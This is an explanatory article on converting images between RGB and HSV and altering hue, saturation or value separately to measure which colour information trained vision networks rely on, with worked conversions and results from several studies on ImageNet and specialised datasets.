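# Separating hue, saturation and value to test which colour information vision networks use

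## Hue, saturation and value, and what separating them can test

Hue, saturation and value (HSV) are three numbers that specify the colour of a pixel. Hue is the colour's position on the colour circle, which runs from red through green and blue back to red. Saturation is its distance from grey, and value is a rough measure of its brightness. Neural networks that recognise objects in photographs usually receive colour as amounts of red, green and blue, which mix the three properties together. A researcher can convert an image to HSV, change one property while keeping the other two numbers fixed, convert the image back and measure how the network's answers change. The results can help predict when a network will fail. For example, a network that classifies skin lesions by hue may make mistakes on images from a camera with a different colour balance, while a network that uses patterns of light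 and dark should still work.

### Images as red, green and blue numbers

A program reads a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, which Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes as an array with height, width and channel dimensions. Each pixel has an entry for red, green and blue (RGB), and in the usual 8-bit format each entry runs from 0 to 255. A pixel of (255, 0, 0) is pure red, (255, 255, 0) is yellow, and any pixel with three equal entries is a grey, from black at 0 to white at 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognition networks, contains 150,528 numbers.

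In photographs the three channels hold much of the same information. A surface that passes into shadow gets darker in red, green and blue at once. Birchfield measured a correlation of 0.954 between the red and green channels of one photograph. In *Colors of the Sublunar*, Koenderink and van Doorn (2017) examined a picture of pebbles with about five million pixels. They calculated the covariance matrix, which shows how much each channel varies and how strongly each pair varies together, and its smallest entry was 92% of its largest. The main direction of variation ran almost exactly along the line from black to white and had about 40 times as much variance as the other two directions combined.

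Pebbles are drab, but Koenderink and van Doorn also analysed other images and databases. After rescaling the channel values, they found that the same ratio ranged from 1.8 to 23, with a median of 4.4, whereas three independent channels of equal variance would give 0.5. They attribute the correlation to the light that natural surfaces reflect, which changes gradually across the spectrum. A surface that reflects much green light therefore tends to reflect a good deal of red and blue too.

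This is why deleting the red channel would reveal little about which colour information a network uses. The network could still get most of the red channel's information from the green channel, and the deletion would change hue, saturation and brightness together.

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image as a grid of red, green and blue values and returns a label such as "strawberry". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The first layer of a CNN has small filters, often a few dozen. Each filter is a set of weights for a patch a few pixels across, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The network moves each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and typically sets negative sums to zero. The results from each filter form a grid called a feature map, and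 the next layer applies its own filters to all the feature maps from the first. After many layers, the network calculates a score for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network returns the label with the highest probability. During training, an optimisation procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a large set of labelled images.

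No step in this arithmetic calculates hue. A filter with the same weights for red, green and blue responds to the sum of the three channels, which in effect means light and dark. A filter with a weight of +1 for red and −1 for green gives zero on every uniform grey and a positive sum on reddish patches. Training can produce either kind of filter or any mixture of the two, so we need experiments to find out which aspects of colour a trained network uses.

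### The conversion to HSV and back

HSV comes from computer graphics. Smith (1978), working at the New York Institute of Technology, published the conversion between RGB and HSV in *Color Gamut Transform Pairs*. Painting programs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had by then used it for about four years. Pink and brown are hard to mix from red, green and blue, so Smith's model copied the way a painter chooses a pure pigment, then adds white for a tint or black for a shade.

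Smith also pictured the three numbers by representing a pixel's red, green and blue as three bars. The height of the tallest bar is the value. The height of the shortest is the amount of grey in the mixture, and subtracting it from all three leaves at most two bars. The proportion between those two determines the hue. Saturation is the fraction of the tallest bar that remains after the subtraction.

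OpenCV's *Color conversions*, a manual page for a widely used image-processing library, sets out the formulas for channels that run from 0 to 1:

V = max(R, G, B)

S = (V − min(R, G, B)) / V, with S = 0 where V = 0

The formula for hue depends on which channel is largest. With C for the chroma, V − min(R, G, B), the three cases are:

| Largest channel | Hue in degrees |
|---|---|
| Red | H = 60 × (G − B) / C |
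| Green | H = 120 + 60 × (B − R) / C |
| Blue | H = 240 + 60 × (R − G) / C |

The first formula gives a negative number for colours between magenta and red, so one adds 360. A grey pixel has a chroma of zero and therefore no hue. OpenCV sets its hue to 0, the same number as for red. Smith left the hue undefined, and his C code in *The HSV-RGB Transform Pair* returns −1 to mark this.

The pixel (200, 100, 50) is a burnt orange. Dividing its red, green and blue channels by 255 gives 0.784, 0.392 and 0.196. Red is the largest, so the value is V = 0.784. The chroma is 0.784 − 0.196 = 0.588, and the saturation is S = 0.588 / 0.784 = 0.75. The hue is 60 × (0.392 − 0.196) / 0.588 = 20°, a third of the way from red at 0° to yellow at 60°.

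To return to RGB, divide the hue by 60 and split the result into a whole number I and a remainder F. Then calculate:

M = V × (1 − S)

N = V × (1 − S × F)

K = V × (1 − S × (1 − F))

V is always the largest channel and M the smallest. The middle one is N or K, and I determines the order:

| I | Hue range | (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° to 60° | (V, K, M) |
| 1 | 60° to 120° | (N, V, M) |
| 2 | 120° to 180° | (M, V, K) |
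| 3 | 180° to 240° | (M, N, V) |
| 4 | 240° to 300° | (K, M, V) |
| 5 | 300° to 360° | (V, M, N) |

For the burnt orange, 20 / 60 gives I = 0 and F = 0.333. M is 0.784 × 0.25 = 0.196, and K is 0.784 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.667) = 0.392. The first row of the table then returns (0.784, 0.392, 0.196), the original pixel.

If the same surface falls into shadow and each channel drops by half, to (100, 50, 25), the value drops to 0.392, while the hue stays at 20° and the saturation at 0.75. Birchfield used this property to pick out a computer-drawn orange disk that was bright on one side and dark on the other. Selecting pixels by hue recovered the disk exactly, while fixed limits on red, green and blue missed the dark side and gave an overlap with the true disk (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 0.71.

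Real photographs separate less cleanly than this, and value in particular matches perceived brightness poorly, since pure red, yellow and white all have V = 1. Ordinary greyscale conversion instead uses luma, the weighted sum 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, which is 0.487 for the burnt orange.

### Reliance and available information

When people ask what a network "attends to", the useful meaning for colour is reliance, which is how much a trained network's output depends on a kind of information in its input. If removing the hue from a set of images does not change the network's outputs, those outputs did not depend on hue.

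Attention also has a technical sense in transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent vision systems. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch with a weighted sum of information from all of them. The attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to another's update, but they do not alone show whether it contributes its hue, its brightness or the edge of an object. An ordinary CNN can rely on hue as heavily as any transformer, although it has no attention weights.

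Heat maps, which use bright areas to mark the parts of an image that contributed most to one answer, have a similar limit. Many come from attribution methods, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as methods that split a single prediction into contributions from each input feature. For a photograph of a robin, the map may be brightest over the red breast. This gives the location but doesn't show whether the network used the redness, the vividness, the contrast with the wing or the outline.

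It is also somewhat unclear what the contributions mean. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes them from causal effects, which are the changes in a prediction when someone intervenes on a feature, and warns that most attribution methods measure association unless further assumptions hold. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods whose contributions add up to the model's output, and whose contributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the contributions for each model. It proves that a user cannot reliably infer from such a method's results alone even whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly.

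The information available in a channel is a property of the images. It is what some classifier could predict from that channel, whether or not a given network relies on it. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives a small example. The training set held two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The objects were rectangles in one class and round shapes in the other, so either object was enough to identify the class. The trained network classified both images correctly. It still scored 100% on the edge objects alone, but only 50%, the rate of guessing, on the central objects alone. The network had therefore learned not to use the central objects, even though they were enough to identify the class.

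In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same gap in health records for 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but left out body mass index. They then used Shapley values to calculate each feature's importance. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features can become known.

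One version of the calculation sets a feature by intervention, which breaks its link with the other features. This version correctly gave body mass index zero credit, since the model never receives it. The other version uses the known features to estimate the unknown ones. It gave body mass index some of the credit because body mass index correlates with the features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues regard both versions as legitimate. A customer refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the data and very little about any particular model.

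### Three kinds of test

Suppose a network sorts photographs of lemons and limes. The fruits differ in hue, but in these photographs the lemons are also brighter and more pointed.

The most direct test is to change one channel in the images and give them to a trained network without changing its weights. A researcher can remove the hue differences (channel ablation) or add the same angle to the hue of every pixel (a hue shift), which can turn lemons green. If the network now labels the lemons as limes, it relied on hue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measure reliance on shape, texture and colour by suppressing one of them at a time, and report the remaining accuracy as a fraction of the original. They distinguish reliance from preference, which earlier experimenters measured with images whose cues disagree, such as the shape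 of one object filled with the texture of another. A network can favour a cue in such images because it is conspicuous, yet rely on it little in ordinary photographs. The cues in an image of a green lemon also partly disagree, so a hue shift mixes reliance with preference more than an ablation does. Even with an ablation, the drop in accuracy reflects both the network's reliance and the amount of useful information that the alteration destroyed, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

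In channel-only training, the researcher converts the whole training set to, for example, hue-only images, trains a new network on them and tests it on other hue-only images. This measures how much information about the label the channel contains. If the new network separates lemons from limes 95% of the time, hue contains enough information to do so at least that often. A poor score proves less, because the network may have been too small or the training too short. Neither score shows whether the original network uses hue, because that network was trained on different images and may have learned to rely on brightness instead.

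In the third kind of test, researchers record the activity of individual units inside the trained network, where a unit is one neuron or one feature map. They can plot a unit's response to many hues as a tuning curve, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the colour from the network's internal activations. These methods can show what the network represents and at which layer, such as whether some unit responds more to yellow than to green, or whether hue is still recoverable close to the output. But a network can carry such information without using it to determine the output. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which shape remained encoded in intermediate layers even when it did not determine the output. Similarly, the lemon-and-lime network could have a sharply tuned yellow unit, but later weights could cancel out its effect on the label. Researchers would need to change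 the input or the unit itself to detect this.

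## Making the single-channel images

### Replacing the removed channel

Every pixel needs three numbers, so a researcher who removes one channel has to put something in its place. The simplest choice is a constant. Setting every hue to 0° while keeping saturation and value turns the burnt orange (200, 100, 50) into the red (200, 50, 50), and a photograph into reds, pinks and greys. This removes the hue differences, but the training set probably contained few such photographs, so some of the network's mistakes may come from the odd look of the image instead of the missing hue.

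Researchers who delete regions of an image call this problem missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reported that blacking out pixels pushes a network's predictions towards unrelated labels. In one example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the CNN ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, no matter which regions the experimenters removed. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that detected a brain tumour in a scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view.

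A reddened photograph may confuse a network less than a picture full of black squares, but the same check applies. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network gives each label before and after the alteration. If p(k) is the share of unaltered images that get label k, and q(k) is the share of altered ones, the measure is:

D = Σ q(k) × log(q(k) / p(k))

This is zero when the shares match. If the network starts to classify a large share of the reddened photographs as "tomato", the constant has added misleading evidence as well as removing hue.

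The dataset mean is often a less conspicuous replacement. Saturation and value can be averaged normally, but hue is an angle, and the ordinary average of two reds at 350° and 10° is 180°, which is cyan. The mean hue is instead the angle found by averaging the sines and cosines of the hues. If the hues are spread evenly around the circle, both averages are close to zero and the angle means little. *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2017) reports visible artefacts from this problem when a network predicts colours for a photograph.

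Setting saturation to 0 also removes hue, since every pixel becomes grey. Setting it to a constant such as 0.5 keeps the existing hues but adds colour to grey pixels. For example, a grey of (128, 128, 128), with its hue stored as 0°, becomes (128, 64, 64), so roads and concrete walls turn reddish. It is safer to leave nearly grey pixels as they are.

Another option is to shuffle the hues among the pixels within the image. This keeps the proportion of each hue but destroys the layout, so a strawberry among leaves becomes red and green speckle. This fine texture was not in the original and may itself cause errors. Taking the hue channel from a different photograph avoids the speckle, but adds the outlines of another object and perhaps the typical colour of another label. The test then measures a mixture of reliance and preference, as it did with the green lemon. Averaging the network's outputs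 over hue channels from many photographs reduces the influence of any one.

Burgert and colleagues suppress colour with ordinary greyscale conversion and with a channel shuffle, which reorders the red, green and blue channels. Swapping red and green turns the burnt orange into (100, 200, 50). Its hue moves from 20° to 100° while its saturation and value stay the same, so the shuffle scrambles hue without removing it. Greyscale conversion removes hue and saturation together and does little other damage. Jiang and colleagues measured local variance, fine detail and two kinds of edge similarity after greyscale conversion, and all four stayed between 0.994 and 0.996 of their original level.

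### Returning to RGB and feeding one channel

If a network trained on RGB images received hue, saturation and value directly, it would apply its red-channel weights to hue angles, and its output would be meaningless. Tests on such a network therefore need to convert the images back to RGB. A network trained from scratch can learn from the HSV channels.

Converting an image back to RGB can reintroduce the removed information in another form. To make a hue-only image, a researcher might keep each pixel's hue and set saturation and value to 1. Yellow areas then have a luma of 226 out of 255 and blue areas only 29. Although every pixel has the same value, a network with only light-and-dark filters could separate the two, so a good score on these images doesn't show that the network has colour filters.

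If the researcher keeps only one number per pixel, a network with three inputs needs some adaptation. The documentation of timm, a library of pretrained vision networks, describes the usual workaround, which is to copy the number into all three inputs. The library itself does something equivalent: it adds up each first-layer filter's red, green and blue weights and uses the sum as the weight for a single input. For a pixel x, copying gives

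w_R × x + w_G × x + w_B × x = (w_R + w_G + w_B) × x

so both methods give the same result. They also silence the same filters. A filter with +1 for red and −1 for green gives zero on any copied image, whether the copied number was a hue, a saturation or a value.

Normalisation can break this equivalence. Most pretrained networks subtract a mean from each input channel and divide by a standard deviation, and these values differ slightly between red, green and blue. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained a network on greyscale versions of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs with 1,000 labels. It copied the grey channel three times and kept the means and standard deviations used for colour images. This is sensible for a pretrained network too, because a grey pixel then produces the same three inputs as it would in an ordinary photograph.

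One can replace the first layer so that it accepts two numbers per pixel, such as saturation and value. *The Shape of Events* did this and trained the whole network from scratch. timm can instead reuse the pretrained red and green weights, multiplied by 1.5 to make up for the missing third input. Those weights were fitted to red and green, so they are only a starting point for further training.

### Value against luma

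HSV's value ignores all but the largest channel. The table compares it with three other measures of brightness.

| Colour | Value (0 to 1) | HSL lightness (0 to 1) | Luma (0 to 255) | CIELAB lightness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure blue | 1 | 0.5 | 29 | 32 |
| Pure yellow | 1 | 0.5 | 226 | 97 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 255 | 100 |

Blue and yellow are 180° apart on the colour circle. A 180° hue shift that keeps saturation and value fixed therefore turns a dark blue area into a bright yellow one and raises its luma almost eightfold. If a network then fails, it may have relied on the area's brightness rather than its hue.

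A value-only image has the opposite fault, because it can lose differences in brightness. For example, on a pure blue road sign with white lettering, the letters have a luma of 255 and the background 29. In the value image both have the maximum value of 1, so the lettering disappears. A network that then fails to recognise the sign seems to need colour, though an ordinary greyscale photograph might have been enough.

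Setting saturation to 0, the easiest way to remove colour in HSV, has the same issue. Converting back to RGB then gives (V, V, V), which is the value image. The burnt orange becomes a grey of 200, whereas ordinary greyscale conversion gives 124. Luma is a weighted average of the red, green and blue values, and V is their maximum, so this method makes every coloured pixel lighter than ordinary greyscale conversion does. Two researchers who both report accuracy "without colour" may therefore have tested quite different images.

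### Where hue breaks down

Hue is an angle, but software stores it as a number that jumps from its highest value to its lowest at red. Hues of 359° and 1° are almost the same red, but in a single-channel image one is nearly white and the other nearly black. A tomato whose hues vary slightly around 0° therefore becomes black and white speckle. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HVI*, call this "red discontinuity noise". They found it when brightening dark photographs in HSV, where it left visible artefacts in red areas.

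The jump also spoils any operation that averages neighbouring pixels, including resizing and blurring. Hues of 350° and 10° are both red, but their ordinary average is 180°, so a line of cyan appears between them. *Regularization with Metric Double Integrals of Functions with Values in a Set* (2018) shows the effect in noise removal. A standard method left artefacts in the hue channel, and a method that treated hue as a circle removed them. So one should resize the RGB image before calculating the hue.

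Colours close to grey cause more trouble, because their hue is unstable. The pixel (101, 100, 100) has a hue of 0°, (100, 101, 100) has 120° and (100, 100, 101) has 240°. The three look the same to the eye, but in a hue image they differ as much as red, green and blue. Camera noise or a rounding error can turn one into another, so a grey wall becomes a patch of random hues.

Saturation has the same weakness near black. The pixels (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both look black, but the first has a saturation of 1 and the second has a saturation of 0. Yan and colleagues call the resulting errors black plane noise.

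Part of this instability comes from storage. With 8 bits per channel, a pixel whose largest channel value is 1 out of 255 can have only six hues, 60° apart. For 8-bit images, OpenCV stores hue as half the angle, which limits it to steps of 2°. Calculating hue in floating point avoids the 2° steps, but such dark pixels still have only six possible hues.

Many photographs have lost colour detail before the conversion starts. The JPEG format separates luma from two colour-difference channels, and often keeps only one sample from each colour channel for every block of two by two pixels. It usually rounds the colour samples more coarsely too. Boundaries are therefore blurrier in a hue image than in a luma image of the same scene, and a network trained on hue may score lower partly because of the file format. Saving the altered images as JPEG would lose more detail, which a lossless format such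 as PNG avoids.

A hue image still contains a good deal of shape. An orange among green leaves has a sharp outline in hue, and selecting pixels by hue was enough to recover the computer-drawn disk in Birchfield's example. Noise in the hue can also reveal an outline, because the smooth hue of a blue car ends where the speckled hue of the grey road begins. A network that recognises hue-only images may therefore be using the outlines of objects. To test hue without shape, a researcher also has to destroy the layout, by shuffling the pixels or by giving a classifier only the proportion of each hue.

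### Encoding hue without the jump

A standard way to remove the jump is to replace the angle with its sine and cosine. Hues of 350° and 10° then have the same cosine, 0.985, and sines of −0.174 and 0.174, so the two reds are close together again. Another way is to record the shorter distance around the circle to each of several reference hues. The distances from 350° to red, green and blue are 10°, 130° and 110°, and those from 10° are 10°, 110° and 130°.

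Kuang, Cha and Cha (2024), in *Enhancing Image Classification through Exploitation of Hue Cyclicity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared both encodings with the plain angle in a paper for the FLAIRS conference on AI research. They trained CNNs on photographs of 102 kinds of flower and on photographs of food, and kept saturation and value as inputs in every case. For the sine and cosine they added 1 and divided by 2, so that the inputs ran from 0 to 1. The accuracies on test images were:

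| Hue encoding | Input channels | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain angle | 3 | 83.43% | 80.53% |
| Distances to red, green and blue | 5 | 84.31% | 80.85% |
| Sine and cosine | 4 | 83.45% | 80.36% |

Kuang and colleagues write that both encodings beat the plain angle on both datasets, but in their results sine and cosine scored 0.17 percentage points below it on food. The distances gained 0.88 points on flowers and 0.32 on food. These differences are small, and the paper gives one accuracy for each setting, with no range over repeated training runs. The five-channel network also has more weights in its first layer. The food dataset is called Food101 in the text but Food11 in the table, so it is unclear which they used. These results are weak evidence that the distances help and essentially no evidence that sine and cosine do. A CNN may learn to treat both ends of the hue scale as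 red.

None of these encodings solves the problem of greys, which still get the code for red if the software stores their hue as 0°. A remedy is to multiply the cosine and sine by the chroma C:

x = C × cos(H)

y = C × sin(H)

Every grey is now at (0, 0), and the burnt orange, which has a chroma of 0.588, is at (0.553, 0.201). The near-greys (101, 100, 100) and (100, 101, 100) are both within 0.004 of (0, 0), so the difference in hue between them, 0° versus 120°, now barely changes their coordinates.

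Yan and colleagues use a version of this for their colour space, multiplying the cosine and sine by the saturation and by a function of value that falls almost to zero at black. Training adjusts how steeply the function falls. The formulas above do the same with a fixed slope, since chroma is saturation times value. Other papers apply the weight to the error measure instead of the image. *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning* gives a pixel's hue more weight in training when its chroma is higher. *A spatial hue similarity measure for assessment of colourisation* (2020) compares the changes in hue across two images and uses a function of chroma to discount changes too faint to notice.

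Weighting is a problem in a channel experiment because x and y then contain chroma as well as hue, so a network trained on them may succeed by using how vivid the colours are. An alternative is to keep the unweighted sine and cosine and give all near-grey pixels the same fixed code, but this marks where the grey objects are. I know of no encoding that contains all of the hue information and nothing else.

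### Other colour spaces

HSL has the same hue as HSV but replaces value with lightness, the average of the largest and smallest channels. Lightness is a better choice than value when white has to stay distinct from pure colours, as with the road sign, though blue and yellow still have the same lightness. HSL's saturation is less useful than HSV's because it divides the chroma by the largest chroma possible at that lightness. A very pale yellow of (1, 1, 0.9) therefore has a saturation of 1 in HSL, compared with 0.1 in HSV.

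A space with luma and two colour differences works best for removing colour altogether. In YCbCr, which JPEG uses, Y is the luma, Cb is proportional to blue minus luma and Cr to red minus luma. Setting Cb and Cr to 0 gives the ordinary greyscale image. All three are weighted sums of red, green and blue, so they don't jump at red or become unstable near grey. In *A Case for the Use of Chroma Cartesian Colour Representations* (2025), Payne and colleagues found that the spaces that consistently beat RGB for training on plant photographs had a similar structure, with a separate brightness channel and two colour coordinates.

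YCbCr does not completely separate brightness from colour either, and Yan and colleagues note that this caused colour shifts when others used it to brighten photographs. Some combinations of luma, Cb and Cr also fall outside the valid RGB range. For example, raising the luma of pure blue to 0.5 while keeping Cb and Cr fixed gives red, green and blue values of 0.386, 0.386 and 1.386, and standard image files cannot store a channel value above 1.

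CIELAB is the better choice for comparisons with human vision. The International Commission on Illumination designed it so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences in perceived colour. It has a lightness axis L\*, an axis a\* from green to red and an axis b\* from blue to yellow. Rotating colours in the a\*b\* plane while holding L\* fixed changes their hue with little change in perceived lightness. But the conversion depends on which exact red, green and blue the file refers to, and many rotated colours fall outside the range that RGB can represent. For example, no screen can show a blue as light and as vivid as pure yellow.

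HSV is still convenient for studying hue and saturation separately. YCbCr and CIELAB can also provide an angle and a distance from grey, but their angles are also unstable near grey. In HSV, any hue can go with any saturation and value, so an altered pixel is always a valid colour.

### Two ways to shift hue

*The Shape of Events* tested networks with the usual shift of H, in steps of 36°. The alternative works directly on the RGB numbers. If red, green and blue are the three edges of a cube, the greys lie on the diagonal from black to white, and one can rotate every colour about that diagonal. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, use this rotation to build networks that share filters across hues. For an angle θ, with a = (1 − cos θ) / 3 and b = sin θ / √3, it gives:

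R′ = (cos θ + a) × R + (a − b) × G + (a + b) × B

G′ = (a + b) × R + (cos θ + a) × G + (a − b) × B

B′ = (a − b) × R + (a + b) × G + (cos θ + a) × B

The rotation keeps the average of the three channels fixed, while the HSV shift keeps the largest and smallest channel values fixed. At 180°, the rotation turns the burnt orange (200, 100, 50) into (33, 133, 183), and the HSV shift turns it into (50, 150, 200). The original has a luma of 124, compared with 109 after the rotation and 126 after the HSV shift, so the HSV shift preserves brightness better for this colour.

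The rotation can move vivid colours outside the cube. Pure blue, (0, 0, 1), becomes (0.667, 0.667, −0.333). Software has to bring the negative number back into range, and setting it to 0 gives a dark yellow with a luma of 151, whereas the HSV shift gives a luma of 226. Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that some pixels need this correction, but found that it had limited consequences for their networks. The correction also loses information, so rotating back does not restore the original colour.

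Steps of 120° are a special case because they only move each channel's number to the next channel. The two methods then agree exactly, no colour leaves the cube, and three steps return the original image. Luma still changes. For example, one step turns pure blue, with a luma of 29, into pure red, with a luma of 76.

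## Changing one channel in the images given to a trained network

### The procedure

As a baseline, a researcher records the trained network's labels for a set of unaltered test images. The researcher then shifts the hue of those images by 10°, 20°, 30° and so on, runs the network on each version, and plots accuracy against the size of the shift.

The share of images that keep their baseline label is also worth plotting. If a hue shift turns 50 correct answers into mistakes and 30 mistakes into correct answers in a set of 1,000 images, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, although at least 80 answers changed. The share of unchanged labels can also be measured for images without a known correct label.

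Equal losses in percentage points can be different proportions of the original accuracy. A loss of 20 points leaves three quarters of the original accuracy if a network started at 80%, but half if it started at 40%.

### Hue shifts and greyscale images on ImageNet

*The Shape of Events* applies this test to ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, using ImageNet's validation photographs. The network labels 73.9% of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy averages 61.8% over ten hue angles, from 0° to 324° in steps of 36°. Excluding the unaltered images at 0°, the average over the nine real shifts is about 60.5%. The network scores 62.4% on greyscale images, so shifting the hue lowers accuracy slightly more, on average, than removing colour.

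The paper's main subject is event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel. Its authors used a "teacher" network that others had trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. They then trained ResNet-34 "students" on the ordinary colour photographs. One student learned from the correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities for each label, and another from the teacher's probabilities alone. For comparison, they trained more networks of the same design in other ways:

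| Training of the ResNet-34 | Unaltered images | Average over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| Labels and a teacher trained on edge maps | 71.1% | 66.1% | 65.1% |
| Random noise added to images | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 72.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
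| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |

The student that learned only from the event-camera teacher loses about one point of accuracy when the image colours change, so it hardly relies on colour. The ordinary network loses more than 11 points but is still more accurate on greyscale images. The drop in accuracy therefore shows how much a network relies on colour, but the accuracy that remains is more useful for choosing a network for a camera with unreliable colour.

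Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist them. The adversarially trained network keeps 75% of its accuracy on greyscale images, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary one. *The Shape of Events* suggests that adversarial training discourages the use of fine texture and so may strengthen reliance on colour. But the ordinary network also trained for 120 passes through the data with RandAugment, a set of random image alterations that includes colour changes, while the adversarial one trained for 50 passes without it. Either difference could account for some of the extra reliance on colour.

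A preference for shape does not protect a network from colour changes either. The same networks were tested on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Of the labels that matched either the shape or the texture, 57% matched the shape for the adversarially trained network, 43% for the one trained partly on stylised images and 21% for the ordinary one. Yet the adversarially trained network lost the most accuracy under hue shifts, and training on stylised images made little difference to the loss.

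The average over angles also hides how much accuracy varies between them. The ordinary network's accuracy falls sharply at certain angles, while that of the student with only the event-camera teacher barely changes. If a camera shifts every hue by the same angle, the accuracy at that angle matters more than the average.

Another student was trained partly on greyscale versions of the photographs. It scores 74.6% on unaltered images and 69.5% on greyscale ones, about seven points above the ordinary network's greyscale score. Greyscale photographs therefore contain enough information for a ResNet-34 to reach at least 69.5%. Most of the ordinary network's drop comes from its learned reliance on colour, although such drops usually also reflect information lost from the images.

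A longer, more modern training procedure reduced the average loss of accuracy over the nine real shifts only slightly, from 13.4 points to 12.0. It raised accuracy to 75.9% on unaltered images and to an average of 64.0% over the shifts. The main ResNet-34 students all used the same random seed, so differences of a point or less, such as the gain from added noise, may be due to chance.

### People, other networks and other kinds of image

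Burgert and colleagues tested both people and networks on greyscale images. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and clock. Twenty participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked a category. The networks labelled the same images. The table shows the fraction of their original accuracy that people and networks kept after the researchers removed colour, texture or local shape. They removed texture by smoothing the image while preserving its edges, and local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

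| Observer | Without colour | Without texture | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.924 | 0.795 | 0.276 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.618 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.217 |
| ConvMixer | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.437 |
| EfficientNet | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.240 |
| CLIP | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.758 |

People lost almost no accuracy without colour. Among the 12 networks, MobileNetV3, a small CNN for phones, lost the most. EfficientNet and CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions, lost the least. Both were trained on hundreds of millions of images beyond ImageNet. EfficientNet is a CNN that depends heavily on local shape, so a network can perform well without colour and still process images quite differently from a person.

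These fractions are higher than those for ResNet-34, which kept 0.845 of its accuracy on greyscale images. One reason is that the task is easier, since confusing two breeds of dog is a mistake on the full set of 1,000 labels but not here. The researchers also chose mainly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. However, they counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. If the network's most probable category counts as its answer, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 0.944 of its accuracy instead of 0.924.

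In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, 77.6% lost more accuracy without texture than without colour. The network relied unusually heavily on colour for labels including sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots, chains and gongs. Many of these objects have no single typical colour, so the network may have been using the colour of their surroundings.

Colour matters much more in some specialised fields. To compare tasks with different numbers of labels, Burgert and colleagues corrected for guessing:

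Relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten labels, chance accuracy is 10%, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of 15 datasets: five of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images.

Converting images to greyscale reduced performance only slightly on everyday photographs when the network had first trained on ImageNet. It reduced performance much more on most of the medical sets, which included stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Performance also fell notably for networks trained on aerial and satellite images, perhaps because colour helps to distinguish types of land cover, but these networks relied most on texture.

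Part of this contrast arises because the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were also more sensitive to the loss of colour than those that started from ImageNet weights. For satellite images, starting from ImageNet weights reduced the losses from removing texture or colour by up to 20%, while for medical images the overall pattern stayed broadly the same.

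The researchers also removed both texture and shape, leaving only colour. The ImageNet-trained networks then lost nearly all their accuracy, whereas they did best when only shape remained. Colour therefore seems to help these networks mainly in combination with other information. The test doesn't measure how well a classifier could do with colour alone, since these networks had never trained on shuffled and smoothed images.

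### One random shift against the worst of a thousand

Some earlier effects look much larger. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images while keeping value fixed. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images with ten labels such as "cat" and "truck". The accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer CNN, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%.

The 5.7% is the share of images that the network classified correctly at every try of a random search. For each image, a program drew a random hue shift from the whole colour circle and a random saturation shift from a range that started at zero and widened with each try. It stopped when the network misclassified the image or after 1,000 tries.

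The first try changed only the hue and fooled the network on a little over 14% of images. Hosseini and Poovendran do not say whether this figure includes the 6.4% of images that the network misclassified before any change. If it does, the hue change caused mistakes on only about 8% of images.

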